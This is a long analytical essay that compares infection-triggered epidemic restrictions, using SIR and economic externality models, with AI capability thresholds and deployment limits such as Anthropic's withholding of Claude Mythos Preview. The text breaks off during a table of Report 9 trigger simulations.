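# Epidemic restrictions and AI deployment limits: does tying activity to the measured danger reduce total risk?

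## What is being compared: epidemic restrictions and AI deployment limits

Economic epidemiology is the study of how people's choices about contact affect the spread of a disease and what governments can do about it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments tied restrictions to the level of infection. Restaurants, for example, closed when cases rose past a set number and reopened when cases fell. Some AI developers now use similar limits, holding a model back or slowing work on the next one when a measurement shows a dangerous ability. Some policy writers want governments to impose such limits too. One could argue that if these limits make sense for a virus, they also make sense for AI. Whether that argument works depends mostly on whether the limits reduce the total harm or only delay it.

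Germany's "federal emergency brake" of April 2021 is a clear example of epidemic restrictions tied to measured danger. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021), a press release on the ruling that upheld the rules, they applied in any city or district where new infections over seven days had exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row. They were lifted after five working days in a row below 100. *Antrag auf abstrakte Normenkontrolle beim Bundesverfassungsgericht* (Brandner, Jacobi and colleagues, 2021), a parliamentary motion against the statute, reprints its text. The statute closed restaurants to diners but allowed takeaway and delivery. It also became stricter as infections rose, with schools moving to alternating classes at 100 and mostly stopping in-person teaching at 165.

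On the AI side, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put the model on general sale. Only a consortium of technology companies got access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not know about) in critical infrastructure. The company later said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would release models of this kind to everyone only once it had safeguards robust enough to stop people misusing their cyber abilities. To its knowledge, no developer had yet built such safeguards.

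In both cases, someone gains from an activity, such as eating out or selling access to a model, and some of the harm falls on people who had no say in it. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to others that the person choosing the activity does not count. The size of the harm depends on the *state variable*, the quantity that describes how dangerous conditions are now. In an epidemic this is the share of people infected, and in AI it is the capability of the best model. Nobody sees this quantity directly, so health officials use reported cases and developers use test scores as *indicators* of it. A *trigger* is the value of an indicator at which a restriction starts or ends. A *state-contingent restriction* is a limit on activity whose strictness depends on the current value of the state variable.

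An indicator can differ from the thing it stands for. California assigned each county to one of four colour-coded tiers, based partly on its case rate. The California Department of Public Health's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy* explains that the rate lagged by seven days because reports came in late. The state then multiplied it by a factor between 0.5 and 1.4, depending on how much a county tested, so that counties would not be penalised for testing more. A county that tested at twice the median rate and found 12 cases a day per 100,000 residents therefore counted as having 6. Under the March 2021 cut-offs in the department's leaflet *California's Color-Coded County Tier System* (2021), a rate of 12 fell in the purple tier and a rate of 6 in the red. If few enough of its tests were also positive, the county's restaurants could seat people indoors at a quarter of capacity, not just outside.

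The German and Anthropic cases differ in how the restriction ends. Germany lifted its restriction when the danger fell. Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws was never going to fall, and Anthropic's condition for release concerned the defences instead. That condition also includes no number, although Anthropic described the episode as one in which models "cross important capability thresholds".

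### The SIR model and the reproduction number

Most economic models of epidemics build on the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which goes back to work by Kermack and McKendrick in 1927. It sorts a population into people who can still catch the disease (S), people who have it and can pass it on (I), and people who have recovered and are immune (R). Each letter stands for a share of the population. In the notation of the economist David McAdams (2020), in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, the model is:

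S′(t) = −β I(t) S(t)

I′(t) = β I(t) S(t) − γ I(t)

S(t) + I(t) + R(t) = 1

The prime marks a rate of change. The transmission rate β is how often people meet in a way that would pass the infection on, and γ is the recovery rate, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. New infections per day equal β × I × S, so there are few when hardly anyone has the disease or hardly anyone is left to catch it.

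The *reproduction number* is the average number of people whom one infected person infects under current conditions. In the model it equals βS/γ, and infection spreads when it is above one. If β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, an infection lasts ten days. At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, each case then leads to 0.3 × 10 = 3 more, so 100 cases lead to 300 and then 900. A restriction that halves transmission lowers the reproduction number to 1.5, and cases still grow from 100 to 150 and then 225. Cutting transmission by 70 percent lowers it to 0.9, and cases fall from 100 to 90 and then 81.

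Without restrictions, the same epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of the population have had the disease. Only a third are then still susceptible, so the reproduction number has fallen to one. Epidemiologists call this point herd immunity. Infections continue after it because many people are still infectious, and with these numbers about 94 percent of the population eventually catch the disease.

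Restrictions lower the transmission rate, β, only while they are in force, whereas immunity reduces the number of susceptible people, S, and lasts in this model. A vaccine gives people immunity without making them ill first. *Protection* here means anything that lastingly reduces the harm from a given level of danger. For AI, candidates include patched software and better monitoring of models.

The textbook model holds β fixed, but people see fewer others when infection is common. This simplification matters to economists in particular. *Economics and Epidemics* (2026) treats the textbook model as the special case in which infection does people no harm, so they have no reason to be careful.

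### What an AI capability threshold is, and what it can limit

A capability threshold is an ability, specified in advance, at which a developer is supposed to add safety measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which would limit the danger itself. Capability is only one factor in risk, but it is much easier to test for. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which uses such thresholds to trigger tighter security and deployment controls. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls such promises "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary.

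Regulators have mostly used computing power as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a former US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Crossing either threshold brings duties but doesn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

A threshold could restrict several things. One is external release, which Anthropic restricted with Mythos Preview. Another is internal use, since a model that the public cannot buy may still be writing code and running experiments inside the company that made it. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the AI Act covers internally deployed systems, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out what the duties mean while a model is running. The paper also points out that thresholds on training compute don't measure how much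 a finished model is used.

A limit can also apply earlier, to training runs or to a company's whole supply of computing power. The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* by felipecalerof estimates that the final training run takes about a tenth of the computing power a company uses for research and development, though this estimate rests mainly on one company in one year. A cap on single runs would therefore leave most experiments unaffected, and experiments produce most improvements in algorithms. The post also argues that the choice of limit should depend on the source of the harm. Limiting how widely people use AI makes sense if the worry is mass unemployment, but not if it is a very capable model that misbehaves.

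### Triggers, fixed limits and bans

A trigger imposes or lifts restrictions according to a measurement. A fixed limit applies regardless of measurements, and a permanent ban has no condition for ending it. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a fixed limit, a global moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computing power, except within a single international body. The moratorium would apply whether or not any model had shown a dangerous ability. It would also loosen as algorithms improve, because the same computing power would then produce a more capable model.

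An AI "pause" can mean different kinds of limit. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 post on how to enforce a pause, lists a freeze at today's frontier, a ban on going beyond a defined dangerous capability, and a ceiling on the number of AI chips any one organisation may hold. Only the ban depends on measuring danger. The AI proposals most similar to the German brake are in felipecalerof's post, which suggests caps that officials can raise or lower as evidence comes in, and circuit-breakers that trip automatically.

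These types of limit can overlap. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes halting a category of work until people can be confident that it is safe, and notes that for some systems this might mean never. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Anthropic did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted its customers eventually to use models of that class at scale. Anthropic's position therefore combined a limit on one model that had no end date with a conditional limit on the class.

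Restrictions are burdensome, and tying them to the measured danger limits the burden to the times and places where the danger is high. The Federal Constitutional Court counted this in the German law's favour, because the curfews and contact rules applied only in districts where the infection rate was above the threshold, and only until it fell. *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics* (2025) offers some theoretical support, finding that under one set of assumptions about costs, the best policy gets steadily stricter as infection becomes more common.

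### The argument in five premises

No published work seems to make the full comparison between epidemic triggers and AI triggers, but some make part of it. The Vox reporter Sigal Samuel, quoted in HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race*, likened slower AI progress to "flattening the curve", with society's capacity to adapt in place of hospital beds. Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* looked to the pandemic for lessons about a gradual arrival of advanced AI. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) applies the SIR equations to a different AI problem, the spread of machine-made text through training data. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, in the strongest form these partial versions seem to allow.

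1. Activity harms others in a way that the person or firm choosing it does not count, and the harm grows as the state worsens.
2. An indicator tracks the state closely enough, and early enough, for a restriction to do some good.
3. Restricting the activity lowers the state, or buys time in which lasting protection grows.
4. The responses of people and firms to the rule do not undo it.
5. AI resembles an epidemic in all four of these respects.

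The conclusion is that limits on AI which tighten with the measured danger reduce total risk.

In epidemic models, the externality follows from the equations, since anyone who catches the disease can pass it on. For AI, it needs a separate argument. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) provides part of that argument, for cybersecurity. In its model, firms that adopt AI bear only part of the loss when someone breaches their systems, so they can deploy more AI than would be best for society. Whether the harm they don't bear also grows with AI capability is a separate question.

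The premise requires restrictions to lower the state or buy time, and the two cases rely on different parts of it. A strict enough lockdown makes infection rarer. Keeping a model off the market doesn't make any model less capable, so a limit on release has to be justified by the time it buys. A limit on training could at least slow the rise in capability. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that society may need "the option to buy time" for security measures and stronger oversight, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for it.

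Withholding a dangerous AI model does little good if attackers benefit from the delay more than defenders do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory deciding whether to release such a model, and assumes that withholding delays only people who have no other way to get the same ability. The paper's baseline uses assumed rather than measured times for finding a substitute, averaging about 1.05 years for well-resourced attackers and 1.43 for ordinary defenders. If these figures were right, withholding the model would give those attackers a head start. As Commey says, it could still be the better policy, because it also keeps the model from casual misusers who would never have found a substitute.

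If the resemblance fails at any one point, the argument from analogy fails. Defenders of triggered limits on AI would then have to argue from evidence about AI, though the limits could still be a good idea.

### Total risk, not risk while the restriction lasts

The test of a restriction is total risk, meaning the expected harm over the whole period, with the restriction compared to without it. The whole period matters because almost any restriction looks good while it is in force. McAdams describes a government that locks down hard while infection is still very rare. Cases drop further but do not reach zero. When the lockdown eases, the virus comes back, and since few people have had it, the population is where it would have been without the lockdown, apart from the losses the lockdown caused.

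Commey writes this sort of total as

J = ∫ e^(−ρt) H(t) dt

where H(t) is the expected harm per unit of time at time t, the sum runs from now into the indefinite future, and ρ is a discount rate that makes later harm count for less. The discount rate needs some care here. At 3 percent a year, a harm of 100 that arrives a year late counts as about 97, so pure delay shows up as a small reduction even though the same people suffer the same harm. To tell delay from reduction, one has to look at the total without discounting too, and over a period that runs well past the end of the restriction, or else the postponed harm drops out of the count.

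## How one person's contacts raise other people's risk of infection

In an epidemic, people start avoiding each other before any government tells them to, because they don't want to get ill. Restrictions help only if this private caution is too weak or if the wrong people are being careful. Economists look for such failures by comparing people's own choices with those of a *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who counts the costs and benefits to everybody. In most of the models, people take too little care at some stage, which fits the first premise of the argument for triggered restrictions, but in some they also take too much.

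### What a person weighs before going out

A simple version of the choice comes from Korinek and Bethune (2020), in *COVID-19 Infection Externalities*. Let a be how active a person is in ways that involve meeting others, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for normal life. Activity brings a benefit u(a), which grows more and more slowly and stops growing at 1. For someone who can still catch the disease, the chance of catching it in a given week is

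β × a × a_I × I

Here β is the transmission rate from the SIR model when everyone lives normally, I is the share of the population infected, and a_I is how active infected people are. One person is too small to affect a_I or I, and so controls only a.

Catching the disease costs the person V, which covers the illness and the risk of death. A little more activity therefore adds V β a_I I to the expected cost. The best level of activity is the one where this equals the extra benefit, u′(a):

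u′(a) = V β a_I I

Someone who is already infected can't catch the disease again, so the right-hand side is zero for them and their best choice is normal life, a = 1. In *equilibrium*, where everyone makes their best choice given what the others do, infected people go out as usual and susceptible people cut back until u′(a) = V β I.

Several of the papers in this field give the benefit the form log a − a, and then the answer is a = 1/(1 + VβI). Korinek and Bethune put β at about 0.83 a week. They find that V is about $80,000 when 1 percent of the population is infected, or roughly 67 weeks of US output per person. With those numbers, susceptible people cut their activity to 0.64 of normal. The paper reports 0.65, and 0.25 when 5 percent are infected. (The benefit function in the paper also has a factor of 0.25 in front, which would take activity down to about 0.3 at 1 percent infected, so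 the reported results seem to leave it out.)

Most of the $80,000 comes from the risk of death. Korinek and Bethune use US Department of Transportation guidance on how much people value avoiding small risks of dying to estimate the value of a statistical life at $10.3 million. They combine this with early Covid-19 death rates and get an average loss of $50,000 per infection, before allowing for crowded hospitals. The loss is about $3,500 for people in their twenties and between $219,000 and $253,000 for people aged 80 and over.

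Suppose that 1 percent of people are infectious and that a contact with one of them passes on the disease 2 percent of the time. One contact in 5,000 then leads to an infection. At $80,000 per infection, the average susceptible person should treat each contact as costing about $16. For someone in their twenties, the figure is about 70 cents.

### What the person leaves out

A planner faces the same disease but adds up the costs to everyone. If W is the total cost of one more infection, and S is again the share of people who can still catch the disease, the planner's conditions are:

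u′(a_S) = W β a_I I, for susceptible people

u′(a_I) = W β a_S S, for infected people

For susceptible people, the only change is that W replaces V. For infected people, the right-hand side is no longer zero, because their activity puts others at risk. Korinek and Bethune estimate that W is about $286,000 when 1 percent of the population is infected, roughly three and a half times the private cost.

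In the example, when 1 percent of people are infected, a susceptible person's contact costs everyone together about $57, but the person considers only the $16 that reflects their own risk. Suppose a haircut is worth $30 more to a customer than going without. The customer goes, although the total cost exceeds the benefit. At 0.1 percent infected, the customer's own cost falls to about $1.60 and the total to about $5.70, so the haircut is worth more than either. A ban on haircuts would therefore do good at 1 percent and harm at 0.1 percent, which is the basic case for tying a restriction to the share of people infected. At 2 percent, the customer's own risk would come to $32, so the customer would stay home without a ban, and a rule would matter only for contacts that people value more.

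The figures for 0.1 percent are slightly too high because they keep the harm from each infection fixed. In the model, that harm also rises with the number of patients, because hospitals fill up. Compared with when the disease is very rare, being ill is 40 percent worse when 1 percent of people are infected and 4 percent worse when 0.1 percent are.

The gap between a person's own cost and the cost to others is largest for people who are already infected. Anyone they meet is almost certainly susceptible, so the expected cost to others of each meeting is 2 percent of $286,000, or about $5,700, while their own cost is zero. A planner who knows who is infected therefore isolates them almost completely and lets everyone else live nearly as usual. When left to themselves, uninfected people cut back to 0.65, which is more careful than they would need to be if infected people stayed at home.

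Often nobody knows who is infected. Korinek and Bethune show that a planner who must then set one level of activity for everybody counts the risk of infection twice, once for the chance that a person catches the disease and once for the chance that they already have it and pass it on. Each infection also costs more in this case, about $576,000, because the planner can contain the disease only by restricting everyone. (The figure is $586,000 in another version of the paper, Bethune and Korinek (2020), *Covid-19 Infection Externalities*.) When 1 percent of people are infected, a contact would therefore cost about $230 in total, compared with the same $16 for the person deciding whether to make it.

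The difference between $80,000 and $286,000 is not exactly the harm that a person does to others in an uncontrolled epidemic, because the two figures come from different simulations. The $80,000 assumes no policy, while the $286,000 assumes that the planner is wiping out the disease, and part of that cost comes from isolating each new patient. *COVID-19 infection externalities*, Bethune and Korinek's short summary of the work, estimates that with 1 percent infected and no intervention, vaccinating one more person would be worth $430,000 to society but only $26,000 to that person. The size of the externality depends a lot on what the rest of society is doing about the disease, but in both comparisons people count only a fraction of the cost.

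### Harm now and harm later

One person's contacts put others at risk in two ways, which Garibaldi, Moen and Pissarides (2023) call static and dynamic externalities in *Static and dynamic inefficiencies in an optimizing model of epidemics*. The *static externality* is the risk that a person who goes out today infects someone else. The *dynamic externality* is the effect of today's infections on everyone's risk in the following weeks.

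The size of the static externality depends on how people meet. Suppose everyone makes twice as many trips. If each trip still leads to one meeting, each trip is as risky as before, and people who go out more raise only their own risk. Garibaldi and colleagues show that the static externality disappears in this case. On a bus or in a bar, though, people also run into twice as many others on each trip, so contacts rise fourfold, but each person notices only the doubling from their own trips.

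In *A tractable model of epidemic control and equilibrium dynamics*, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2025) calculate that people take account of 0.83/2, or about 41 percent, of the immediate cost of being more active. They assume that doubling everyone's activity quadruples contacts, and that people ignore about 17 percent of the cost of their own infection because the rest of society pays for much of their health care.

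The dynamic externality is harder to classify as positive or negative. An extra infection today harms others by leading to more infectious people next week and fuller hospitals. But if recovery makes people immune, it also helps others, because one fewer person can catch the disease and spread it later. The benefit can exceed the harm when the epidemic will end only through herd immunity. A certain number of people then have to catch the disease, and someone who stays at home mostly changes who catches it and when.

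Garibaldi and colleagues call the result a "rat race to shield", in which everybody tries to be among the last to catch the disease. An earlier version, Garibaldi, Moen and Pissarides (2020), *Static and Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Optimizing Model of Epidemics*, simulates a disease with an initial reproduction number of 2.4. If nobody changes their behaviour, the epidemic is over in about 20 weeks and only about 4 percent of people escape infection. (The model's two-week steps exaggerate this. In the continuous SIR model, about 12 percent would escape.) If people choose their own activity, the epidemic lasts closer to 80 weeks and about 40 percent escape. Private caution therefore prevents many infections, but 40 percent is already close to the most that herd immunity allows, which is 1/2.4, or 42 percent. Even more caution would delay infections but prevent hardly any.

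In these simulations, whether people take too much or too little care depends on how bad the disease is. When an infection reduces a person's remaining lifetime wellbeing by 2 percent, people take less care than the planner would choose, especially around the peak. When the reduction is 10 percent, they take too much care in the middle of the epidemic. If treatment also gets worse as hospitals fill up, the planner chooses a flatter peak. With the numbers that Garibaldi and colleagues chose, the planner's path and the private one are then similar, which they describe as a coincidence.

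Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt find that the dynamic externality changes sign during an epidemic. In their model it is negative at first, because an early infection brings society closer to the worst part of the epidemic. After that point it is positive, because each infection brings the end closer. People are therefore too active at first and too cautious later, and a government would ideally switch from discouraging activity to encouraging it. Much of this follows from the assumption that everyone who can catch the disease eventually does, unless a cure arrives first. Under that assumption, caution can save people only by keeping them healthy until the cure.

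People can also be careful too early. Rodríguez (2020), in *A SIR Macro Model*, finds that people start to isolate before a planner would want them to, hoping that others will get infected and build up the immunity. The planner lets the disease spread at first and restricts activity once enough people have had it. About 1.5 percent of the population dies under the planner, compared with about 1.8 percent when people decide for themselves. Since 3 percent of infections in the model are fatal, this means about half the population gets infected under the planner and about 60 percent without one. Herd immunity needs only 44 percent, so the planner saves lives by reducing infections after that point.

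| Model | How the epidemic can end | Private choices compared with the planner's |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Bethune | The planner can wipe out the disease | Infected people are far too active |
| Garibaldi and colleagues, mild disease | Herd immunity | Too little caution |
| Garibaldi and colleagues, severe disease | Herd immunity | Too much caution in the middle of the epidemic |
| Garibaldi and colleagues, vaccine likely | Vaccine or herd immunity | Too little caution |
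| Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt | A cure, after 1.5 years on average, or infection of everyone who can catch the disease | Too little caution early, too much later |
| Rodríguez | Herd immunity | Too much caution early |

The results differ mainly because the infections can be avoided in some models but not in others. If a vaccine is likely, a person who avoids infection this month may never get infected, and nobody else has to be infected instead. The planner then wants more caution than people choose for themselves. Covid-19 vaccines came into use in December 2020, less than a year after the pandemic began, so the models with a vaccine seem the better guide for that disease. An infection can protect other people only if immunity lasts, which all the models of herd immunity here assume. Korinek and Bethune also run a version without any immunity, so nobody's infection protects anyone else.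 In that version, the disease never goes away and about a fifth of the population is infected at any time.

Some people may still gain when others get infected. *Externality and COVID-19* points out that elderly people with other illnesses are worse off until herd immunity arrives, so a short, steep epidemic among everyone else could be better for them than a long, flat one. The flat one might still be better for the population as a whole.

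A contact does more harm to others when more people are infected, if everything else stays the same. But the harm also depends on how many people are already immune and how soon a vaccine will come. A trigger based only on case numbers, such as Germany's limit of 100 per 100,000, would treat an outbreak in March 2020 the same as one in a mostly immune population.

### How far people protect themselves without a rule

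People's private caution, their *voluntary response* to infection, does some of the work of a restriction. McAdams describes the simplest case, a precaution that completely stops a person from catching or passing on the disease and costs c a day in money or trouble. If the person thinks an infection would cost them H, the precaution is worth taking once the share of people infected is above

c/(βH)

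With a transmission rate of 0.3 a day and H at $80,000, a precaution that costs $24 a day becomes worthwhile once 0.1 percent of the population is infected, and one that costs $240 a day becomes worthwhile at 1 percent.

The epidemic then gets stuck at the threshold. Below it, nobody takes the precaution and infections grow. At the threshold, just enough people take the precaution to stop the growth. If more did, infections would fall and the precaution would no longer be worth the trouble. McAdams calls this "epidemic limbo". In the earlier example, where each case leads to three more, about two-thirds of susceptible people must take precautions at the start of this phase. The share falls to one-third once half the population has had the disease, and to zero at herd immunity. Until then, private caution holds the reproduction number at one but never lowers it further.

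Korinek and Bethune's simulation without any policy follows a similar but less tidy pattern. Infections rise for 12 weeks and then fall slowly. Two years later, 0.5% of the population is still infected and nearly half has recovered.

Over a fairly wide range of assumptions, voluntary distancing reduces the total harm of an epidemic by 30 percent at most, according to a study by the mathematical biologist Timothy Reluga that McAdams cites. By contrast, a simulated smallpox attack on a city of a million people, also in McAdams's review, infects about 966,000 if nobody reacts and 306 if everyone quickly cuts transmission by 90 percent. The second number is so small because the simulation assumes that people keep this up even when almost nobody is ill and they have little private reason to.

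In these models, infected people have even less reason to limit their contacts, because they can no longer avoid infection, so they carry on as normal. This is surely too harsh, since people with a fever often stay in bed, and some stay at home to protect others. *Nash SIR* (McAdams, 2020) makes the opposite assumption, that everybody with symptoms isolates automatically. The disease then spreads only through people who don't know they have it. How much they spread it depends on the virus. The SARS outbreak of 2003 infected only about 8,000 people, largely because the virus rarely spread until its carriers were ill enough to be in hospital. The virus that causes Covid-19 can spread from people with no symptoms.

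High risk can also make people less careful. Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, argued that as HIV becomes more common, people with few sexual partners have reason to cut down, but people with many partners may become fatalistic. They may cut down only slightly, or even become more active. A short calculation shows why this can be rational. If each partner brings a risk q, then a person with k partners gets infected with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Giving up one partner lowers that probability by q(1 − q)^(k−1):

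| Risk per partner | Risk avoided by someone with 2 partners | Risk avoided by someone with 20 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| 5% | 4.8 percentage points | 1.9 percentage points |
| 20% | 16 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |

For someone with 20 partners, avoiding one of them lowers the risk of infection more when each partner poses a 5 percent risk than when each poses a 1 percent risk. At 20 percent, avoiding one partner hardly lowers it, because the other 19 would almost certainly infect them anyway.

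This matters for Covid-19 too, at least for people who can't avoid contact at work. Suppose a bus driver meets 100 people a day for 100 days while 1 percent of the population is infectious, with the same 2 percent chance of transmission. The driver has an 86 percent chance of catching the disease from passengers. Skipping a drink with a friend then saves the driver about $2 in expected costs, compared with close to $16 for someone with few other contacts. Because the driver has so little reason of their own to be cautious, a rule about bars would have to make up for almost the whole cost to others.

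Kremer's second point is that uneven caution changes the mix of people who are still out. Suppose that 10 percent of people are infected and carry on as normal, while everyone else halves their activity. Infected people then make up 18 percent of those who are out. Whether this raises the risk for the others depends on the activity. Someone walking in a park passes the same number of infected people as before. But someone who goes there to play basketball, in McAdams's example, will play with whoever is there, so each game is now more dangerous. When some healthy people stay away, other healthy people therefore have a reason to do the same, while the fatalistic ones keep coming. Because of this feedback, Kremer found, the same society could settle at either a low or a high level of infection, and early public health measures might decide which.

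### When one person's caution changes another's

Economists call two people's choices *strategic substitutes* if more of an activity by one makes the other want less of it, and *strategic complements* if it makes the other want more. In the standard epidemic model, people's activity levels are substitutes because when others go out, infection becomes more likely and staying in becomes more attractive. This tends to keep behaviour stable and gives the model a single predicted path for the epidemic.

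In *Nash SIR*, McAdams objects that the standard model treats going out as equally rewarding whether or not anyone else is there, which is reasonable for a walk but not for a party or a day at the office. In McAdams's version, the benefit of going out has one part that doesn't depend on others and one that grows with the number of people around. When other people stay at home, going out becomes less risky but also less rewarding. Essential work is an exception, because the work of those who still turn up becomes more valuable. The distinction also applies to AI developers, whose gain from releasing a model may depend on what their rivals release.

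Suppose an outing is worth $4 by itself plus up to $6 for the company, and the risk of infection would cost $16 if everyone went out as normal. Both the risk and the value of the company shrink in proportion as others stay at home. Activity then settles at 40 percent of normal, where the risk costs $6.40 and an outing is worth the same amount ($4 plus $2.40 for the company). If an outing were worth $10 however many people went out, activity would settle at 62.5 percent. In this example, company makes people cut back further once they start, but it doesn't make them start earlier, since in both cases nobody stays at home until the risk at normal activity is above $10.

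McAdams proves that such a situation has only one equilibrium at any given moment, rather than two, one with everyone out and one with everyone at home. In the same example, this is because company matters more than infection risk only when the risk is below $6, and at that level people go out whatever the others do.

Over the whole epidemic, however, the same virus could cause very different amounts of harm in the same population, because how much people gain by avoiding infection today depends on what they expect later. If they think they will probably catch the disease next month anyway, they gain little by avoiding it now, so they take less care and infections rise, which can make the expectation come true. If they expect others to keep infections low until a vaccine arrives, they gain more by avoiding it now, so they take more care, which can help keep infections low.

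The model also suggests a drawback to acting very early. While infection is rare, other people's caution barely protects a person's health but still deprives them of company, so in the short run it leaves them worse off. This changes as infection becomes more common. Early restrictions may still be worthwhile, since the infections they prevent might have led to many more, but this short-run loss may help explain why people dislike them.

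If expectations matter this much, a government can change the course of an epidemic partly by changing what people expect others to do. McAdams gives the example of a political leader's public statements. A published trigger might have a similar effect, because everyone would know in advance the infection level at which others would have to stay home.

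## What restrictions tied to the state of an epidemic do in the models

When people take too little care on their own, a government can restrict contact. It has to decide how strict to be at each stage of the epidemic and when to stop. Many economists who studied this in 2020 and 2021 modeled a planner who chose the best restrictions for the whole epidemic in advance. Governments often used cruder rules, which switched restrictions on and off at set numbers of cases. Both approaches save lives in the models, but some of the infections they seem to prevent are only delayed.

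### How strict a planner would be

*The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2020) combines the SIR model with a simple model of the economy. People can catch the disease at work, while shopping or in other ways, so those who are still susceptible protect themselves by working and buying less. The government must treat everyone alike, infected or not, and can only tax consumption and return the money in equal payments. The tax represents measures such as closing restaurants, and a rate of 72 percent raises the price of everything people buy by 72 percent.

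In the simplest version, hospitals never fill up and nobody finds a vaccine or a treatment. The best tax then starts at 4.5 percent, rises with infections to 72 percent in week 37 and slowly comes down. A high tax at the start would do little good, because hardly anyone is infected yet. Compared with no policy, the tax reduces deaths from 0.27 to 0.21 percent of the population, a difference of about 200,000 people in the US. Average consumption in the first year falls by 17 percent with the tax and 4.7 percent without it.

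Other versions change the assumptions about medicine. In one, hospitals fill up when many people are ill at once, and the death rate among infected people can rise from 0.5 to 1 percent. In another, a vaccine has a 1 in 52 chance of arriving each week.

| Assumption | Best tax | Deaths without it | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine or treatment, hospitals cope | Rises with infections to 72% | 0.27% | 0.21% |
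| Hospitals fill up | Rises with infections to 110% | 0.40% | 0.22% |
| A vaccine may come | High from the start | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| Hospitals fill up, and a vaccine or treatment may come | Starts at 43%, rises to 76% | 0.40% | 0.26% |

All the deaths in the table are for the case in which no vaccine or treatment arrives, which is why more people die with the early, strict policy in the third row than with the gradual one in the first. The early policy holds infections down from the start in the hope of a vaccine. If none comes, about 100,000 more people die in a country the size of the US than if the planner had never counted on one. In a column for VoxEU, the same economists say that the tax in the last row starts high because hospitals might be overwhelmed and a vaccine might come. It then follows the infection rate.

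*A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown* (Alvarez, Argente and Lippi, 2020) leaves out private caution. Its planner orders a share L of the population to stay at home, where people produce nothing but still have half of their risky contacts. Because a lockdown keeps both infected and susceptible people at home, transmission falls to (1 − 0.5L)² of its normal level, so locking down 60 percent of people cuts it by about half. If 1 percent of people are infected at the outset, the best lockdown starts two weeks later and covers 60 percent of the population after a month and 20 percent after three months. In the published version, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing* (Alvarez, Argente and Lippi, 2021), the best lockdown peaks lower, at almost 50 percent of the population.

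This result depends heavily on the assumption that the death rate among infected people rises as hospitals fill. If the death rate stays the same however many people are ill, the best lockdown is much shorter and milder, and in some cases the best policy is no lockdown. The result also depends on how the planner values a life. If a life is valued at 20 times annual output per person, the lockdown is mostly over after three months, while at 80 to 140 times it is very strict for about nine months. This model also allows a vaccine and a cure to arrive, but only at the same time.

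Jarosch, Farboodi and Shimer include people's own caution in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic* and find a different pattern. Their planner restricts contact at once, when almost nobody is infected, and keeps the restrictions for a long time or until there is a treatment. The restrictions are never very strict, and in a later version of the paper the reproduction number never falls far below one. The policy lowers the expected cost of Covid-19 from $12,700 to $8,100 per American, with fewer deaths and longer-lasting distancing. Chakrabarti, Krasikov and Lamba (2022) also favour a long, moderate lockdown, because people's own distancing provides the rest of the reduction in contact and the economy keeps producing.

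The planner's restrictions get stricter as infections rise in only some of these models. Waiting for a high number of cases before imposing restrictions fits best when the epidemic can end only through herd immunity, or when the main danger is that hospitals fill up. If a vaccine or treatment is likely, that is too late, and the planner would rather start while there is still very little infection to measure.

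### On-off triggers and delay

A government can hardly adjust its rules a little every week, so it may prefer a restriction that is either on or off. Some theory supports this. *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement* (Phelan and Toda, 2021) describes a model by Thomas Kruse and Philipp Strack in which each further cut in transmission is as burdensome as the last. In that model, the best policy always cuts transmission as far as possible or not at all. If the government can keep the restriction up only for a limited time, it should wait to impose it until infections reach a threshold.

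Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated such a rule for Great Britain in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. Their study, known as Report 9, came out on 16 March 2020, and they say it informed policy in the UK and elsewhere. They used intensive-care cases as the indicator because hospitals were likely to test nearly all patients that ill. In their main illustration, schools close and everyone has to reduce contacts once hospitals diagnose more than 100 new intensive-care cases in a week. These measures end when the weekly number drops below 50. People with symptoms and their households isolate throughout.

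The table shows what happens over two years if each early case leads to 2.4 more and the measures end when the count falls to a quarter of the level that triggered them.

| New intensive-care cases a week that start the measures | Deaths | Most intensive-care beds needed | Share of time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
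| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |
| Never | 510,000 | 180,000 | None |

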